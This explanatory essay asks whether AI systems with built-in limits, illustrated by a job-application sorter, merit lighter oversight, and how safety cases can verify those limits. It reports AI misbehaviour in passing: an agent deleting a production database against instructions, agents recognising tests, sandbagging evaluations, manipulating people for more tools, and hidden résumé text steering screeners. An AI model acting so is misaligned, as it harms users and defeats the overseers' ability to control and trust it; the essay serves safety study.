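# Should AI systems with built-in limits receive lighter oversight, and how can the limits be verified?

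## What counts as an architectural constraint, and what counts as oversight

An architectural constraint is a limit that comes from how people built an AI system, or from an ability it never gained in training, rather than from an instruction or a trained refusal. Some systems can do very little, for example, because they have few tools, run in a sealed environment, or were trained on a single task. Oversight means the checks that people put around a system: testing before release, monitoring in use, human approval of actions, and outside audit or reporting. Because oversight costs money and slows work down, one option is to give systems with firm limits fewer checks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, proposes such a trade, with more scrutiny for riskier systems, while low-risk ones "proceed with a lighter touch".

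Suppose an employer receives about 3,000 job applications a year. An AI system reads each application and files it into one of five folders: interview, second look, other department, incomplete, or reject. It has one tool for reading an application and one for filing it, and no internet access. A recruiter opens the folders later. The system runs on the same general-purpose language model that other companies use to write software, browse the web and answer email. Does this system need the same oversight as a general agent built on that model?

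### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, here text into text. A system is the model plus everything people have attached to it, including instructions, tools, passwords, network connections, and the software that runs it all. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for safety questions about a model apart from any application, such as whether it could evade human control. It uses "downstream" for the older engineering question of whether a system is safe where people use it (for a self-driving car, on which roads and at what speeds). *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of a résumé screener on four language models, takes the downstream view. It treats readiness for deployment as a property of the configured system, including its screening rules, prompts and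 permissions, and not of the language model alone.

An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the language model chooses the actions, their order and their number as it goes, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. The sorter is barely an agent by that standard, because it always alternates between reading and filing, and the model chooses only the folder.

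A tool is a function the model can call to read, compute or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting tools to AI agents. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something. The paper also separates narrow tools, which do one job in one place, from general ones, such as control of a web browser. The sorter has a narrow perception tool and a narrow action tool, a design that is becoming less typical. Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and general-purpose tools drove the rise.

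Until a tool runs, the model has only produced text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the model's output, the agent's decision, and the agent's action. The decision happens when a planning component adopts the output, and the action happens when a tool call changes something in the world. In the sorter, the model writes the name of a folder, the surrounding software accepts it as a filing request, and the filing tool moves the application. An engineer can put a check at any of these points.

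What a tool can reach depends on its credentials, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) defines as the passwords, keys or tokens that authenticate a software system or AI agent to an external service. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code tool with the right token. It reaches the same files each way, though the tool lists look quite different. The action space, the set of actions a system can take, therefore depends on tools, credentials and network access together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the term similarly, as the tools an agent has, its permissions, and the systems it can communicate with.

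The sorter's filing credential only lets it move an application from the inbox into one of the five folders, not delete, edit or send anything. It therefore has five possible actions for each application, or six if failing to file counts as one. A tester can list them all, which nobody can do for an agent with a browser.

### Three things that "limited" can mean

People who call an AI system limited may be talking about its capability, its access or its disposition.

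A capability limit means that a model is unable to do something. Such a limit can come from narrow training, which means training a model for one task or domain, or keeping chosen knowledge out of it. For example, a model trained only on job applications and folder labels could not write a working computer virus, whatever tools it had. The sorter has no such limit, because its model can write software.

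A limit on access means the system gives the model no way to use an ability it may have. The sorter's model could draft a rude email to a rejected applicant, but it couldn't send the email because it has no tool for sending email, no credential for a mail server and no network route to one. A sandbox also limits access. It is an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside from reaching other systems.

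A model's disposition is what it tends to do. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the companies that deploy them add their own instructions. These measures leave the ability and the route in place and change only how often the model uses them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such tendencies propensities and notes that more capability consistently improves performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. For example, an overly cautious sorter might put everybody in "second look".

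The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, draws nearly the same lines. Its sources of risk include capabilities, propensities (such as discriminatory bias) and affordances. Affordances are roughly what a model's configuration and surroundings let it do, and access to tools is the first one listed. But usage varies. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as "capabilities", although whether a system can do either depends heavily on its access. A buyer who hears that a product "lacks the capability" to do something should ask which meaning the seller intends.

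Only limits on capability and access are architectural. An engineer can establish that the sorter has no email tool without predicting what the model will write. A claim about disposition is a prediction about behaviour, and it has to cover inputs nobody has seen. Roy and colleagues tested such predictions in a hiring system. They told the models, through the prompt, which users could authorise exceptions, and they marked résumé text as evidence with no authority to change the rules. Compliance with unauthorised requests from insiders fell from about 65% to 1%, and compliance with requests placed inside résumés fell from about 96% to below 6%. Despite this large improvement, the models still complied with some unauthorised requests, and the rate varied between models and settings. A permission check in the application's own code can block an unauthorised change whatever the model returns.

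*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. The instruction was meant to limit the system, but the system still had access to the database. Stein makes the general point that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the agent's tools determine whether that tendency turns into a harmful action.

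The boundary is somewhat blurred. Missing capabilities and trained refusals both result from training, and a model that does badly on a test may lack the ability or may just not be showing it. Evaluators try to tell these apart through elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Access limits consist of software and settings, which people can get wrong, so a limit can be architectural and still fail.

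### Four forms of oversight and what they cost

Testing before release takes time and skilled people. For most systemic risks and evaluation methods, the Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days, but the European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The sorter's employer would more likely run something like a fairness test, and those tests can also be large. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each model on 48,048 candidate profiles for race and another 96,096 for gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, planned 1,490,400 requests across five models. One-word answers take little compute to generate, but the human work is harder to reduce. Roy and colleagues needed fifteen domain experts just to check their job descriptions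 and paired résumés.

Monitoring causes delay and takes attention. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) estimates that agents' actions take roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds. The governance layer has to work within that time, which is too short for a person to think. A monitor for a general agent must also track history, because the meaning of a step depends on earlier ones. For example, opening a personnel file is routine, but it may be a leak if the agent then emails an outside address. The sorter's operator avoids most of this burden, because the sorter's log is a list of applications and folders. But a single unfair filing looks exactly like a fair one, and a pattern of unfairness appears only when somebody compares hundreds of filings.

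Human approval reduces the time the system saves. Suppose the recruiter needs three minutes to read an application. Reading all 3,000 takes 150 hours, and if she reads each one before approving its folder, the employer saves none of that time. If she approves without reading, the employer saves the time, but her approval no longer checks the system's work. The system's recommendations may also influence the reviewer's judgement. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment on résumé screening in which biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions.

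Outside audits and reporting involve fees and staff time, expose confidential material, and depend on existing records. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists fourteen items in what it calls a minimal governance set, including a register of agents, a named business owner, an audit trail, an incident process and a kill switch. For a sorter with two tools, several of these would fit on a page, but someone would still have to write that page and keep it current.

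Different kinds of oversight impose different burdens, so some can be relaxed while others stay in place. Under the Code of Practice, a company may skip independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, but it must still run light-weight benchmarks to show that the model qualifies. The sorter's employer could likewise stop approving individual filings but keep the fairness test, or skip any test of the model's hacking skill but keep the log.

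### What the sorter's limits exclude, and what they leave

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes the aim of governance as productive output, with the expected cost of policy violations held within acceptable bounds. That expected cost is a sum over the ways things can go wrong, each with a probability *p* and a damage *c*:

expected cost = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + …

A constraint that holds pushes some of the probabilities close to zero, and checks aimed at those terms then buy very little. The other terms stay where they were. (A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to deal with both groups.)

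For the sorter in its starting configuration, the alarming terms are the ones near zero. The sorter cannot send applicants' addresses to a stranger, write to candidates, delete records, spend money or attack the employer's other computers. A general agent on the same model might do any of these, by mistake or because somebody manipulated it. Stein reports that agents in ordinary commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these incidents to the agents having tools for irreversible actions.

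IMDA, the Singapore authority responsible for digital and media industries, advises organisations to consider the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. The sorter does very well on scope but less well on autonomy, since nobody checks a filing before it happens. Reversibility depends on the recruiter. She can move an application out of "reject" if she ever opens that folder, but this doesn't help the applicant once somebody else has the job.

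Filing is the only thing the sorter is allowed to do, and it can file unfairly. The evidence on how likely this is is mixed. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. A 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced White-coded names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names. Keita and colleagues collected salary estimates for identical work histories, and the male version averaged 0.98% to 2.82% higher in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role. Part of that gap came from gender-coded descriptions that accompanied the names, and the models were mostly older or smaller ones. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in their four models, but the order of two résumés swayed which one the model preferred, and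 models often gave reasons that conflicted with their decisions.

These results are compatible, because the studies used different models and asked for different outputs. But they mean that the employer cannot infer its own sorter's fairness from somebody else's audit, and certainly not from the tool list. The narrow design may even make matters slightly worse, because five folders are a coarse scale, and Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail judgements did. The filing tool also has no field for reasons, so the log can't help a rejected applicant or an auditor see why an application was filed where it was.

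Applicants can also try to influence the result. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text meant to influence automated screening in about 1% of them. The sorter has to read whatever applicants send, so its limits cannot keep such text out, but they do restrict the text's effect to putting a résumé in the wrong folder.

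Putting an application in the wrong folder can be a serious error. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Those claims concern screening, which is the only task the sorter's limits allow.

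## When a constraint could stand in for oversight

If the sorter's employer drops a check, it saves money and accepts some extra risk. For one kind of harm, such as an applicant's file reaching a stranger, the size of that risk is a product of four things:

expected yearly loss = harmful attempts × chance the constraint lets one through × chance oversight misses it × harm

An attempt here means any event that would cause the harm if nothing stopped it. It might start with a hidden instruction in a résumé, a mistake by the model or misuse by an employee.

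All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, the constraint lets through one in 1,000, monitoring misses one in ten of those, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is

100 × 0.001 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 a year.

Without monitoring, nothing catches the attempts that get past the constraint, and the loss is $100,000. Monitoring is therefore worth $90,000 a year. If it costs $200,000, the employer would do better to drop it and accept the loss.

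The answer applies only to harms that the constraint blocks. For unfair filing, the second factor is 1 and monitoring keeps its full value.

### Doubt about the constraint

The figure of one in 1,000 assumes that the constraint is really there. But perhaps an engineer left a test credential in the system, or a network rule covers the old server and not its replacement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the constraint is absent, in which case every attempt gets through. The overall chance of getting through is then

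0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095.

The expected loss rises to about $5.1 million without monitoring and $0.51 million with it. Monitoring is now worth about $4.6 million a year, far more than the $200,000 it costs.

About 98% of the loss without monitoring comes from the 5% chance that the constraint is absent. Making the constraint ten times stronger would save only about $86,000 a year, whereas reducing that chance from 5% to 1% would save about $4 million. So an employer with this much doubt should pay to check the constraint before paying to strengthen it. With these numbers, dropping the monitoring makes sense only once the chance that the constraint is absent falls below about 0.12%.

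The average hides two very different situations. In 19 cases out of 20 the constraint is present, and the unmonitored employer expects to lose $100,000 a year. In the twentieth case, every attempt succeeds and the employer loses $100 million. That last figure is too high for damage that is easy to see, because the employer would shut the system down after the first few losses. It is more realistic for a slow leak that nobody notices. (Noticing is a form of monitoring too, even if nobody budgets for it.)

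### Why the two safeguards must fail independently

Multiplying the two chances of failure is correct only if a failure of the constraint doesn't make monitoring more likely to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

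A constraint and a monitor can easily fail for the same reason. For example, the same administrator account might control both the sorter's permissions and its log, so one mistake could open a route out and also stop the log from recording its use. If half of the constraint's failures also disable the monitor, the monitor misses 55% of the attempts that get past the constraint, and the monitored loss in the doubtful case rises from $0.51 million to about $2.8 million.

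Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions. They compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that fit easily into current training, such as training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests one advantage of architectural constraints. A missing network connection has its own ways of failing, but it doesn't depend on what the model learned in training.

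### The case for relief

Reviewers are scarce, so time spent on one system is unavailable for others. In the example, cutting the monitor's miss rate by one percentage point saves $1 million a year on a system with no constraint, but only $1,000 on one where the constraint is certainly present. If there is a 5% chance that the constraint is absent, the saving is about $51,000. So an employer that should keep monitoring the constrained system may still be right to give most of its reviewers' time to other systems.

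Overloaded reviewers also do worse work. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, while operational pressure gradually led those it had to approve decisions with little scrutiny. Gwern also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps left unimproved limit how much faster a whole process can get. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed.

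In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil describe how a large company might ration oversight. Their framework gives each agent two scores from 1 to 5, one for what it is able to do and one for what the company allows it to do. The permission score cannot exceed the capability score, and reviewers lower it until they find the risk acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. A capable agent may end up with little freedom, while a weaker one may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. The sorter is a third combination, a capable model with a tiny scope.

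Lighter checks for limited systems would also give companies a reason to leave out tools they could do without. If every system faces the same checks, a company saves nothing on oversight by leaving such a tool out.

### Designs and rules that favour limits

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very advanced AI need not be a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could become as general as a single agent. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Each service could still know a great deal about the world, which would help a translator, for example. Its limits would apply to its task and to the resources and information it receives and sends out. The sorter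 is a small AI service in this sense, because it uses a knowledgeable model for a narrow job.

Drexler claims only that this arrangement mitigates the problem of controlling advanced AI. He warns that AI services could empower bad actors and even help people build dangerous agents.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing agency from the system itself. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the ways to act, and have no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is true. Each answer would have one correct probability, so in theory the system would have no freedom to choose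 a different one for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate this ideal.

A Scientist AI could also monitor other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. In the formula, this reduces the chance that oversight misses something, so the independence condition applies. Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model for this job. If the agent runs on the same model or a closely related one, the two may make the same mistakes. The long-term plan, to train the Scientist AI from scratch by a different method, gives better reason to expect them to fail independently.

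*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) poses a dilemma for this use. It argues that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful system. But if the filter is as intelligent as the system it guards, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. Bengio and colleagues answer that people may build agents despite the risks, and a trustworthy guardrail would then be better than none. That is reasonable, but it makes a Scientist AI an addition to risky agents, when its original appeal was as an alternative to them. Dung and Mai add that a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They doubt that private laboratories would accept that disadvantage, and suggest public funding.

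Aguirre proposes to change the law so that limits pay. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he identifies the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence as the main danger. Under the liability scheme in the essay's appendixes, developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Several kinds of system could return to ordinary liability, which in the United States usually depends on fault:

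- "weak" systems, which perform below human experts at their intended tasks
- "narrow" systems, designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks
- "passive" systems, which can do little without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification"
- systems that used relatively little computing power, or that come with a guarantee of safety or a negligible expected harm

Except for the computing threshold, a developer would claim this relief with a safety case, which an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve.

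The sorter might not qualify under Aguirre's definitions. Its tasks are fixed, but nobody trained its general-purpose model specifically for them. The system is passive in most respects, but a modest modification, such as adding an email tool, would change that. Limits on capability therefore fit the definitions better than limits on access, because access is much easier to restore.

The appendixes also contain a separate scale of safety requirements. A system that is weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence faces none. A system that is strong in one of them may need a safety case before deployment, depending on the risk and use. A system that is strong in two needs registration, a safety case and independent audits, and one that is strong in all three needs official approval of a safety plan before training. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, counts as strong in intelligence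 but not in generality. So a specialised system can outperform human experts and still face fairly light requirements.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would regulate agents by how long they operate without a human. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, and reasons that developers can exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a weapon. What remains is the danger from long sequences of individually harmless actions. A developer would submit three things to a regulator:

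- the action space
- the maximum number of actions before a human must intervene
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

The regulator could allow sequences of *T* actions if there is enough evidence that all shorter sequences carry very low risk. Only actions with outside effects, such as calls to another company's software, would need to count toward *T*.

The step from *T* − 1 to *T* is less secure than it looks. For an agent with ten possible actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by ten, from 1,000 at length three to 10 billion at length ten, so no developer can test more than a tiny share of the longer ones. The rule relies on new sequences resembling old ones, and Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk. Enforcement is also a problem. Osogami suggests, among other options, building the limit into the agent's own objective so that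 it finishes in time or shuts itself down, but the limit would then depend on the model's disposition. A counter in the surrounding software that cuts off the agent's tools at the limit would be an architectural constraint.

### Will limited systems stay limited?

Gwern argues that people won't settle for "tool AI", which only provides information and leaves people to decide and act. They will want "agent AI", which acts by itself. Gwern's economic argument is that people want results more than advice. A driver would rather be taken to a destination than given directions, and a trading firm cannot wait for a human to approve each trade. As the AI improves, the human becomes the slowest part of the process and eventually introduces errors. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions,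 and around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, even if they automate much of their work. He distinguishes taking part in each step from guiding and monitoring the system, which people can do without slowing it down. For example, an employer can let the sorter file applications at full speed while a person sets the criteria and checks samples. This answers the worry about strategic control better than the worry about routine actions. Stein measured a rise in action tools, which suggests that users want systems that act, as Gwern predicted.

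Gwern's second argument is that agency makes systems more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that passively receives data. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict human moves and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

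But most of Gwern's examples involve choices during training or inside a computation, which need no access to email, money or other people's computers. AlphaGo could only place stones on a board. Drexler similarly argues that open-ended learning can produce skills for bounded tasks. A developer can therefore use many of the methods Gwern describes and still release a system with a small action space. It is less certain that the finished model will have the disposition of a mere tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intend. This is a reason not to infer a harmless disposition from a small action space.

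*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about systems that only make plans. If someone asks such a system for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, the system is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The constraint still holds unless people follow the plan and grant the extra access, but they may have good commercial reasons to do so.

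Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, though the pressure to build them would remain. Supporters of relief can argue from this that if limited systems are at a disadvantage in the market, cheaper oversight and lighter liability would offset part of it. This relief is unlikely to matter much where autonomy is worth far more than the cost of the checks. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that the difference may often be small, because many narrow systems are already superhuman at their own tasks.

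### Gamed categories and dangerous narrow systems

Any benefit for limited systems gives companies a reason to make their systems look limited. Under Osogami's scheme, the developer defines the action space and how to count actions. A developer with a limit of 20 actions might add a tool that runs a long script and count each run as one action. It might also split the work among five agents with 20 actions each, for a total of 100.

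Osogami has a partial reply to each. Osogami argues that an action space isn't fit for deployment if it is so open-ended that nobody can establish whether its individual actions are safe, which would exclude a tool for running arbitrary scripts. For cooperating agents, the regulator could apply the limit to the whole network of linked actions. Osogami admits having no solution for agents that end up working together by chance, and expects some malicious developers to find loopholes, who would then have to be punished by law afterwards.

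Aguirre relies on outside approval of the developer's claim and on the test of modest modification. Both make gaming harder, but they also take up some of the reviewers' time that lighter oversight was supposed to save. Lighter oversight saves work overall only if checking a constraint takes less work than watching the system, which is more plausible for a sorter with two tools than for an agent with fifty.

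Another objection is that a narrow system can still do great damage. Aguirre lists trading bots among his examples of strong autonomy, and a bot that only trades can lose money faster than people can react. Gwern cites the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital as a case where humans struggled to find the problem and intervene in time. Narrow systems can also fail badly in unusual situations, because their training data contain few of them.

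Even a system that takes no actions can have large effects. Gwern's example is Google Maps, which only gives directions but changes traffic in whole neighbourhoods because so many drivers follow them. Dung and Mai warn that a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools, or that people could misuse it.

The best response to these cases is to lighten oversight for particular harms instead of for whole systems. A trading bot with no access to customer records needs little monitoring for leaks of those records, but its trades need as much attention as before. Aguirre's scale allows this because its requirements for a system that is strong in only one respect depend on the system's risk and use. When a system gives advice, the people who act on it are effectively part of the system, and the operator has to examine what they do.

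### Relief by design or by track record

A rival view is that an agent should earn its autonomy. People approve its important actions at first and relax the approvals as it proves reliable. Supporters of this view would not give a new agent more freedom just because its design looks safe. Osogami's proposal combines the two ideas by letting the developer's design fix the action space and the agent's record determine how long it may act alone.

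A track record can reveal failures that nobody thought of when reading the design. In the numerical example, if the constraint were entirely absent, the first attempt would get through. Even a short record can therefore remove much of the doubt that accounted for most of the loss, provided that somebody is watching and the attempts test the right routes. Relief based on a track record has to follow a period of monitoring, while relief based on design could in principle start on the first day.

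A record is much weaker evidence that failures are very rare. If a constraint stops all of 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 30 years at the rate in the example. Deliberate testing can supply attempts much faster, if the tests resemble real attempts. A record may also become out of date when the system gets a new model or tool.

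Osogami warns that a highly capable agent might recognise a test and behave well during it, or act harmlessly until a date after its release. A good record would then be weak evidence of later behaviour. Withholding a credential protects against both possibilities, as long as the agent remains without it.

The choice also depends on whether people can undo the harm. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a developer can reverse, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. The coding agent can build a track record while people correct its small mistakes. The chemical plant agent's first serious mistake may be the accident that oversight was meant to prevent, so its limits have to work before it has a track record.

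The sorter needs both kinds of evidence. A few hundred filings that the recruiter has checked would be a good reason to let it file similar applications without approval. They would be almost no evidence that its network connection is closed, because filing an application never tests the connection.

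## How a safety case uses a constraint

Before the employer relaxes any check on the sorter, it should write a safety case that explains why it thinks the sorter's limits are enough, in a form that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies established safety engineering methods to advanced AI, ties every safety case to a particular context of use. A case for the current sorter would therefore not cover a sorter with an email account.

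### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation with three main parts. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the sorter cannot send an application outside the company". Evidence is anything that supports a claim, such as a test result, a configuration file or an expert's opinion. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

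The top claim of a safety case is usually too broad to prove directly, so the writer breaks it down by decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, "The sorter cannot send an application outside the company" becomes three smaller claims: it has no tool for sending, no credential for an outside service, and no network route out. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, "The sorter files real applications fairly" becomes "The sorter filed 500 test applications fairly".

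Decomposition assumes that the list of parts is complete, and substitution assumes that the test resembles real use. Goemans and colleagues attach these assumptions to the argument as separate "side-claims" so that readers can dispute them.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. For example, a forgotten test credential would be a defeater for the claim that the sorter cannot send applications out. The writer can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim so it no longer applies, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

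Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as simply true or false, but they suggest that later work could attach probabilities. If a safety case needs five independent claims to hold, and each is 95% likely to be true, the case has only a 77% chance of being sound. A constraint can help by shortening the case. For a system with no network connection, one claim about the network can replace a long list of claims about what the model would do online.

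### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Much of the vocabulary for AI safety cases comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). *Safety Cases* focuses on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It sorts the possible safety arguments into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The AI system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
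- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system might be capable of the harm, but measures around it prevent the harm.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser vouches for the system.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on arguments further down this list as AI systems become more powerful, because claims of inability stop being true and control becomes harder to demonstrate.

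An architectural constraint supports an inability argument if the model never gained a capability or its developer removed it. It supports a control argument if the model has the capability but no access to the tools or networks it would need. A trained refusal supports only a trustworthiness argument, because it concerns the model's disposition.

Researchers classify these arguments differently. Clymer and colleagues count erasing dangerous knowledge from a model as a control measure. The model might relearn the facts, so the developer has to keep testing for them and erasing them again. By this reasoning, a removed capability supports an inability argument only if it stays missing when people retrain the model or give it new information. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups real incapacity with trained refusals under "intrinsic" arguments, although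 a model that refuses may still be capable of the harm. Judging a safety case by its evidence is therefore safer than judging it by the label on its argument.

### What each argument has to prove

An inability argument has to meet a demanding standard. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to imagine the system with every restriction removed, for example after someone has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer then has to show several things:

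- A red team, meaning people who look for ways to cause harm with the system, has identified the routes to the harm about as well as real attackers would.
- The system fails at "proxy tasks", which are safe stand-ins for the steps along those routes.
- It still fails after the developer has trained it to succeed at them, and this training is good enough that failure reflects real inability.
- It will keep failing for as long as the safety case applies, even if it learns or people modify it.

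A control argument uses the same steps but leaves the restrictions in place. The red team looks for ways around them, and the developer has to show that neither the system nor its users can use those workarounds. The developer also has to show that the restrictions exist and that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could run the model without the restrictions. Preventing theft matters less for the sorter because other companies already use the same model without the sorter's limits, and the employer's case covers only harm done through the sorter.

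Clymer and colleagues divide the control argument for an isolated system into two claims: the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels, and it cannot cause unacceptable harm through those channels. It is easy to prove the first claim and forget the second. The sorter's channel is its filing tool, which cannot send an application to a stranger, but an unfair rejection would happen through it.

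A company that buys a general-purpose model will usually find a control argument easier to make than an inability argument, because it only needs to know what the finished system lets the model do, not everything the model can do. Control evaluations, which assume that the model is working against the control measures, provide evidence on whether those measures hold. But the argument no longer holds once somebody changes the configuration. Isolation also rules out a lot of useful work. Clymer and colleagues rate it as practical and potentially very strong, but note that most cognitive tasks require some interaction with the world.

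### From a cyber risk to a test result

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template to show what an explicit inability argument looks like. The developer wants to claim that a model, even without safeguards, isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument gets from that claim to a test result in four steps.

1. **Risk model.** The developer describes an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
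2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. One set of exercises covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them.
3. **Threshold.** The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. To know what score this corresponds to, evaluators need to find out how real non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search.
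4. **Test results.** Evaluators run the exercises with the model working alone, with some human help, or as an assistant to human volunteers. If the scores stay below the threshold, they support the claim about the attacker, which in turn supports the claim about cyber risk.

At each step, the developer replaces what matters with something easier to measure, which can introduce defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. A developer under commercial pressure might pick exercises that its model happens to fail. A hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators and get better performance from the same model. The model might also score badly because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit its capabilities, or because it underperformed on purpose.

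The four steps cover only familiar kinds of attack, because developers can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. So even a successful inability argument doesn't remove the need for monitoring. They also list two defeaters for this part of the case: harm might occur before the developer can respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

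Tools added after release can weaken a safety case even if the model never changes. A test result describes the model with the tools and scaffolding that evaluators gave it. Scaffolding is the software around a model that helps it plan, keep notes and call tools. After release, customers may connect a web browser, write better scaffolding or train the model further on specialised data. Goemans and colleagues warn that such additions can dramatically improve performance. They suggest setting cautious thresholds and watching public leaderboards for what others achieve with similar models. However, if the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model.

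Capability gains in newer models cause a similar problem. The summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises having less confidence in the argument as scores approach the threshold. Small doubts about the tests then matter much more. Clymer and colleagues call the distance to the threshold the margin of safety, and give GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

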